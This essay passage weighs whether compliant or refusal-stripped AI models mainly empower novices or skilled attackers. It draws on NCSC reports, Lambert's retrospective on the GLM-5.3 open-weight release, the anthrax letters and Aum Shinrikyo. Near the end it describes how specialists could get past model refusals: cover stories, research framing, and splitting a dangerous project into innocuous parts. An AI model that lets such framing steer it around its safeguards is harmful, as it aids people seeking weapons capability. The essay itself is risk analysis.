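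This part of the prediction now looks wrong. Kimi K3 has since completed about half the steps of AISI's simulated network attack, and Artex can direct agents through a whole intrusion. In May 2025 the NCSC still thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. It again predicted that novices would improve from a low base, mainly in opportunistic information gathering and disruption. By 1 December 2026, according to KBY Technologies, the agency was describing AI's progress in hacking as a step change.

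### A multiplier or a substitute for skill

Constantin reports that the NCSC's 2026 annual review calls it almost certain that AI will act as a force multiplier. If AI multiplies existing skill, novices gain little because they have little skill to multiply. But the user's skill matters much less if an agent can carry out an attack alone. The next table compares these two cases using invented numbers. In the last column, the attacker relies on either their own skill or the agent, whichever is more likely to succeed.

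| Attacker | Chance of success without AI | AI triples the chance | AI succeeds alone 15% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 3% | 15% |
| Skilled criminal | 20% | 60% | 20% |

With the multiplier, the novice gains two percentage points and the skilled criminal gains 40. With the independent agent, the novice gains 14 and the criminal gains nothing. The case for stopping novices is therefore much stronger if AI can replace skill than if it only multiplies skill.

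Schneier writes that all current models do better in the hands of skilled attackers but increasingly act alone with little prompting, and both claims are probably true. How much the attacker's skill matters likely depends on the target, since an agent working alone may succeed against a poorly protected small business but fail against a bank with a good security team.

The NCSC's description of recent attacks fits easy targets best. An interview with GCHQ published by BCS, the British professional body for computing, reports that attackers are using AI to make their attacks faster rather than more sophisticated. According to Martin, the agency's November post on AI-driven attacks said that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability. But a novice is less skilled than the typical attacker, so tools that add nothing for an experienced criminal may still give a novice new capabilities.

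A reader's comment on Schneier's essay raises a useful objection to arguments based on the number of novices. A defence that stops one script kiddie stops all of them, because they use the same tools in the same way. Ten thousand novices who direct the same agent at the same known flaw will all fail once the victim installs the update, though a flaw that lets in one of them lets in the rest. The expected-harm sum can include 10,000 separate attempts, but a defender may be able to lower the success rate for all of them at once.

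### Who does the most serious damage now

States, rather than novices, carry out most of the worst cyberattacks on Britain. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, traced three quarters of the past year's attacks on critical infrastructure to hostile states. The remaining quarter would include those by organised criminals, novices and unidentified attackers. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* adds that most incidents the agency considers nationally significant come directly from states, although ransomware remains the most common threat to most firms.

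Serious incidents cause only part of the total harm. Constantin cites government research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year. Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from a 2025 attack large enough to slow national economic growth. If the two figures are comparable, that attack accounts for little more than 1% of the annual total. Much of the rest presumably comes from many smaller attacks, some of which people with little skill could carry out.

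These figures come from a period when novices mostly lacked strong compliant models. They show that low-skill people have not been the main source of the worst attacks, which supports the selection argument as a description of the past, but they cannot establish what the same people will do with better tools.

### The release of GLM-5.3 as an uncontrolled test

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August 2026, and copies with its refusals removed appeared within days. The model had nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview in some of Anthropic's hacking tests. If access to such a model were enough to make large numbers of people dangerous, attacks should have risen soon afterwards.

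*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits a claim Lambert made a few weeks earlier. More than a month after the release, Lambert had written that there was little public evidence of much change. Lambert went further and argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. In Lambert's view, the leak would have led to more attacks, but it would have accelerated an existing trend rather than created a new kind of risk. On this reasoning, people who predicted unprecedented harm from open-weight models had made a testable forecast that seemed to be proving wrong.

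More reports of attacks followed, along with a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that some people called "Black October". On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert said "fine" had been the wrong word for an expensive and difficult period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software, and gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than catastrophe.

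Part of Lambert's defence was that finding a flaw is only one stage of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site and then use the files. Lambert's point is fair for a single exploit, but it may be less reassuring if agents can also help with the other stages.

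The October disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because defenders find and report flaws too. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. On 3 November experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attackers exploiting such flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true, because attacks may have risen much less than disclosures, or victims may have taken weeks to notice and report the attacks.

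### Why timing cannot settle the matter

Even a clear rise in attacks after August would not establish that GLM-5.3 caused it. The change in reported attacks has at least three parts:

change in reports = effect of GLM-5.3 + effect of other changes + change in detection and reporting

Only the total is visible, so the effect of GLM-5.3 can't be separated from the effects of other changes. Artex had appeared in the summer, resellers were offering access to closed models, and other cheap open-weight models were improving. Security teams were also looking harder for signs of AI. A 50% rise could mean that GLM-5.3 had a large effect, or that these other changes accounted for all of the increase. A flat total could also hide a real effect if defenders were fixing flaws faster at the same time.

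The type of attack is better evidence than the timing of how much the rise in attacks depended on GLM-5.3. The model was unusually good at finding new flaws and turning them into working exploits. If criminals were using that ability well, more attacks should have relied on previously unknown flaws. The NCSC instead found that the AI-driven attacks used familiar weaknesses, and the FBI most often found DeepSeek's models on attackers' Artex installations. This suggests that much of the rise did not depend on GLM-5.3, although a careful attacker who used an unknown flaw would be harder to catch and might be missing from these reports.

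Identifying which class of actor was responsible is even harder. A novice, a criminal group and a state contractor can all run the same attack software with the same model, and they may leave similar traces on a victim's network. Lambert mentions the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance as one of the autumn's major incidents. The Record reported in November 2026 that the FBI had later blamed North Korea. Binance, after its own investigation, described months of preparation, some of which may have come before GLM-5.3's release. It would be a mistake to count that theft as evidence of what novices can do with open-weight models, even though the timing fits.

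Police could learn more from seized computers, which might show who operated a model, which version they ran and whether anyone had removed its refusals. The last detail matters because an attacker could instead have given GLM-5.3 a cover story, and refusals that resist fine-tuning might not have stopped that.

### Money, skill and intent in past attacks

Past biological attacks do not fit the pattern implied by the three-way division of actors, in which money, skill and intent to do serious harm rise together from opportunists to states.

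Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed despite its wealth and trained scientists. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory had prepared and mailed them alone. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges. In 2011 a US National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from, so some doubt remains about the FBI's conclusion.

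If the FBI was right, one specialist using an employer's laboratory did more harm with a biological agent than Aum did. The specialist had the knowledge and access that Aum lacked, and needed little money. Two cases can't support a general rule, but they show that a budget is a poor measure of how dangerous someone is.

A durable refusal would have made little difference in either case, even if modern AI had been available. Aum could have paid someone to remove it, and the anthrax specialist already knew how to handle the material. A model would probably most help someone in between, with enough training to use its advice but not enough to manage without it.

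### Specialists without machine-learning skill

A chemist, a microbiologist or an engineer at a water company may have only an ordinary salary and not know how to alter a model. Such people don't fit the division into opportunists, criminal groups and states. They are exceptions to the selection argument, because they may be dangerous without being able to remove a refusal.

They may also get more from a compliant model than a complete novice would, if Hong and colleagues are right about why their participants gained so little. Someone with years of laboratory experience could spot a wrong reagent in a model's answer, while many of the novices in the trial could not.

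Very few specialists seem to want to do harm. Schneier notes that any doctor could explain how to poison someone without leaving a trace, and that many virus researchers know how to make a biological weapon, but that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare. Schneier's explanation is that long training also instils a moral code. If so, AI would be dangerous because it gives people the ability without the years of professional training that teach restraint.

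Readers of the essay suggested another explanation, that long training filters people out. Teachers may fail students who seem dangerous, and impulsive people tend to give up before they qualify. If the first explanation is right and training mainly teaches restraint, a model that replaces training removes an important protection for novices. But if training mainly selects patient people, many of those who want to do harm will lack the patience for a long project even with a model's help. The trial gives a slight hint of this second effect, since 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions even though the organisers paid them by the hour. But people often leave studies for reasons other than impatience.

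Both explanations imply that specialists with bad intentions are rare, but each could matter a great deal. Suppose ten such specialists each have a 1% chance of success alone and a 5% chance with a compliant model. The model adds 0.4 expected successes. For 1,000 novices to add as many, the model would have to raise each one's chance of success by 0.04 percentage points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a safeguard that stopped even a few specialists could be worth as much as one that stopped many novices.

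Durable refusals might not stop many low-budget specialists. These specialists often can't remove a refusal, but they have a better chance than other low-budget actors of getting past one without removing it. A biologist, for example, can phrase questions as legitimate research and may have a real job that makes the questions plausible. A biologist is also better placed than a novice to divide a dangerous project into harmless-looking parts and reassemble the answers.
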